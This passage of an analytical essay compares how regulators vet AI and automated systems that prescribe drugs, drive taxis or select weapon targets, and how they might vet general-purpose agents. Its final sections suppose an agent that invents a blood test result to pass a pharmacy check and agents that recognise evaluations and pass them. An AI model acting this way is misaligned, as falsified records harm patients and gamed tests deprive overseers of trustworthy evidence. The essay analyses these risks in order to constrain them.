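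The second condition is strict, but a small group of patients can't provide much evidence about it. If only five of the first 100 patients have a reason for a hard stop and the system catches all five, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Nolla could learn more by also testing the system on invented patients who should trigger a hard stop. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that, according to Nolla's chief medical adviser, the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. How much this helps depends on how many of those cases were dangerous and how well they resembled real patients.

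The limits on what the app may prescribe probably protect patients more than the early reviews do. It can choose among only eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. It can't prescribe isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that the pilot covers only adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes people who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems. Nolla must report any harmful reaction to the state within 24 hours.

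John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, says AI shouldn't practise medicine alone and doubts that it can meet the standards expected of people. When discussing the renewal pilot, he had also warned of a slippery slope from prescriptions to diagnostic tests. Nolla's plans give that concern some support, since its medical adviser hopes to extend the service to patients as young as 13 and the company is exploring birth control. A good record of prescribing creams would be little evidence that the system could safely prescribe hormonal contraceptives, which can cause blood clots in some women, so each extension would need its own trial.

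The state seems to have learned from the earlier dispute. Nolla met the licensing board before the pilot began. A physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews, so the person judging the evidence has less reason to want the company to succeed.

Neither pilot gives the AI its own licence. According to MobiHealthNews' *Proposed legislation paves the way for AI to prescribe drugs*, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would have come closer by letting AI qualify as a practitioner eligible to prescribe if a state authorised it and the FDA approved it. That status would make it easier for an AI to prescribe, but would not by itself give the software a stake in prescribing well.

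### Cruise and the duty to be candid

California's regulation of Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, shows how a regulator can judge a supplier's trustworthiness when it can't judge the machine's. In 2023 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles issued separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and serving the public. A company had to certify that it had tested its cars, but no state examiner gave its software a driving test.

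On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but also struck her. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A careful human driver would probably have stayed stopped. This was a failure of competence, and Cruise later recalled 950 cars to fix the software.

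Three weeks after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver. The main reasons it gave were that the cars were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise's staff had shown officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and hadn't told them about the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video.

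A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that Cruise's staff had tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably prevented officials from seeing all of it. The staff knew about the dragging but didn't mention it because they expected the video to show it. The firm blamed poor leadership and hostility towards regulators more than a plan to deceive. But in 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and it paid a $500,000 fine.

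The DMV needed Cruise to be candid because it depended on the company for most of its evidence. If a company hides one serious failure, a regulator has to doubt its other reports, including those about crashes that were minor. Even a software update that stopped cars from dragging people couldn't restore confidence in the people reporting on them. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

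### European rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act applies one set of requirements to many kinds of work. It classes a system as high-risk when its intended purpose could seriously affect people's safety or rights. A refill agent that counts as a medical device would probably be high-risk. According to Ferrario and Hatherley, the provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling such a system, to check that it meets the Act's requirements, and must then keep monitoring how it performs in use.

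Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must state the accuracy in the instructions for use and protect the system against errors, faults and attacks, including attempts to corrupt its training data. The article doesn't set a minimum figure for accuracy. A single figure would make little sense, because a refill agent and a tool for sorting job applications need very different requirements. Without one, however, much of the judgement falls to technical standards and to whoever carries out the assessment.

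Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who supervise a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A provider can supply a stop button and a warning, but neither ensures that a tired doctor will notice when the system wrongly approves something.

The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, was to apply its requirements to most high-risk uses from August 2026, and to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

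The Act also requires the provider to have a system assessed again if a change goes beyond what the original assessment covered and affects either the system's compliance or its purpose. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that smaller changes may need no new assessment but still alter how a doctor should rely on the system. Under a similar FDA arrangement for medical software, the maker describes in advance what it expects to change and how it will check that each change is safe.

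### Learned components in aircraft

Aviation regulators normally expect a manufacturer to trace each part of an aircraft's critical software to a written requirement. Engineers can't do this for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from millions of numbers learned from data, and no single number corresponds to a requirement such as "detect the runway".

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed an approach it calls learning assurance. Its 2024 guidance asks developers to define the conditions in which a component will operate and show that the training data represent those conditions. They must then show that the trained model performs acceptably on new data, and that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the version they tested. The guidance covers systems that assist or work with people, and leaves more independent ones for later. It excludes models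 that keep learning in flight.

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration makes the same distinction between a "learned" system, which stays fixed after training, and a "learning" one, which continues to change. It recommends introducing AI gradually, starting where failures would do little harm. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because that could obscure who is responsible for it.

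Keeping the model unchanged after testing means that the test evidence still applies to the software in use. This requirement would also rule out an agent whose vendor replaces the underlying model every month without repeating the tests. Airlines get fewer improvements this way, but regulators have good reason to accept this because very low failure rates take so long to demonstrate.

### Weapons that can choose targets

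The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise that judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to activate a weapon. The directive doesn't require a person to approve every strike.

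Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must operate within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before development begins and again before the military uses it, though the directive exempts some types, such as certain defences against incoming missiles. Engineers must also retest the weapon after significant software changes.

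These rules require more than a test of whether the weapon hits its targets. As Wood's example of the two targeting systems showed, a weapon can strike reliably without any regard for civilians. Wood adds that the same drone may be trustworthy for one mission but not another. A regular army unit fighting a similar enemy might value a highly lethal drone, while peacekeepers would have little use for it. Test results from the first setting would be of little help in deciding whether the peacekeepers should trust it.

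The phrase "appropriate levels" allows for such differences but makes the requirement hard to enforce. Two commanders could disagree about how much judgement is appropriate, and outsiders may never see the evidence for either view. The directive relies on the commander to show restraint, so its effectiveness is limited by how well the commander understands what the weapon will do.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

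A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic raised the question of whether the military could trust an AI supplier as well as its product. Anthropic sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Armed forces are understandably concerned about this, since a commander who relies on a model during an operation needs to know that its supplier won't change or restrict it over a policy disagreement. Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its views. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

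On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation, accepting the government's argument about influence. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that month. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The government's argument concerns who controls Claude, so better test scores wouldn't answer it. On its own, the argument could also apply to any supplier that updates its models or can refuse to provide them. The government could reply that Anthropic's stated objections made interference more likely. But it is better for a buyer to learn a supplier's limits before signing a contract, when it can still go elsewhere, than during an operation. Hawley considers declining work one isn't willing to do part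 of being trustworthy.

The same influence can also make a system safer, because the supplier needs it to correct a dangerous fault or stop an attacker from exploiting a weakness. A military buyer could reduce the risk by running a fixed copy of the model on its own computers and approving each update, but it would then wait longer for corrections.

### What takes the place of a check of character

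These regimes vary in how strictly they test competence, but none relies mainly on testing what the system is trying to do. The table compares what each uses instead.

| | Evidence of competence | Safeguards on how the system is used | How permission can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease | Trial at ten clinics with targets set in advance | Three possible reports, a defined group of patients and a maker that accepts liability | The FDA can withdraw its authorisation |
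| Utah's prescriptions | Agreement with physicians, who review every case at first | Short drug lists, referral rules and lawsuits | The state can end the pilot |
| Driverless cars in California in 2023 | The company's own testing, first with a safety driver | Permit conditions and a duty to report honestly | The DMV can suspend permits |
| High-risk systems under the AI Act | Assessment before sale and monitoring afterwards | Human oversight, records and security | Authorities can order a system off the market |
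| Autonomous weapons in the United States | Realistic tests against an adaptive enemy | Senior review, limits on time and area, and a commander's judgement | The military can stop using the weapon |

*Intentional machines* (2022) divides trust in medical AI into reliability, competence and intentions. Regulators can examine the developer's intentions more easily than the system's. A company has records, employees who can give evidence and money to lose. Regulators can also check a limit on what a system may prescribe far more easily than they can check its aims.

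This approach works well when the system has few ways to misuse its ability. The eye-disease system can't invent a test result to get past a pharmacy's check, and Nolla's app can't prescribe a dangerous pill if the pharmacy accepts only the eight permitted creams and gels from it. Even if one of these systems had learned the wrong goal, its limits would keep most of the possible harm small.

### Are these methods enough for general-purpose agents?

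A general-purpose agent is harder to contain, because its usefulness comes from being able to do many kinds of work. If the clinic's agent could also read email, book appointments and order supplies, a drug list would limit what it prescribes but not what it writes to patients or enters in their records. The regulator would have to consider combinations of actions that nobody listed when approving it, such as changing a test date in one program so that another will accept a prescription.

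Liability also works less well when harm is hard to trace. If the agent approves methotrexate after inventing a blood test, the patient and her doctor may blame the drug and never discover the false record. The vendor would then pay nothing and might never learn of the fault. If the agent's training rewarded a lack of complaints, the vendor could profit from the behaviour that harmed her until someone investigated.

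Suspending an AI agent can disrupt more patients' care than suspending a doctor. When a board suspends one doctor, her patients can usually see another. If 1,000 clinics depend on the same agent, suspending it could delay prescriptions at all of them on the same day, and a regulator might hesitate for that reason. For the threat of suspension to be credible, clinics would need enough staff to cover the agent's work, or a second system from another supplier.

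The AI Act places separate duties on companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models. They must evaluate these models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and reduce any serious risks to society. This comes closer to a character check than anything in the table. But a company can test a model without knowing that a clinic will later connect it to a pharmacy, so the tests may miss dangerous behaviour that this particular job might provoke.

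OpenAI voluntarily cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its conduct in tests. A regulator could require agents in dangerous work to pass tests in which the honest decision means failing a check or annoying a patient. Agents that recognise the tests could still pass them, so the tests would supplement limits on the agents' actions, not replace them.

For now, the safest way to admit a general-purpose agent is to give it a narrow job and enforce the limits outside the model. The clinic could let its agent renew prescriptions for forty drugs, deny it permission to edit test results, and have the pharmacy reject any other prescription it sends. The agent would be less useful, but the regulator could then examine a defined task, as the FDA did with eye disease. If the vendor later wanted the agent to order tests or start new treatments, it would have to apply again with evidence about those tasks.
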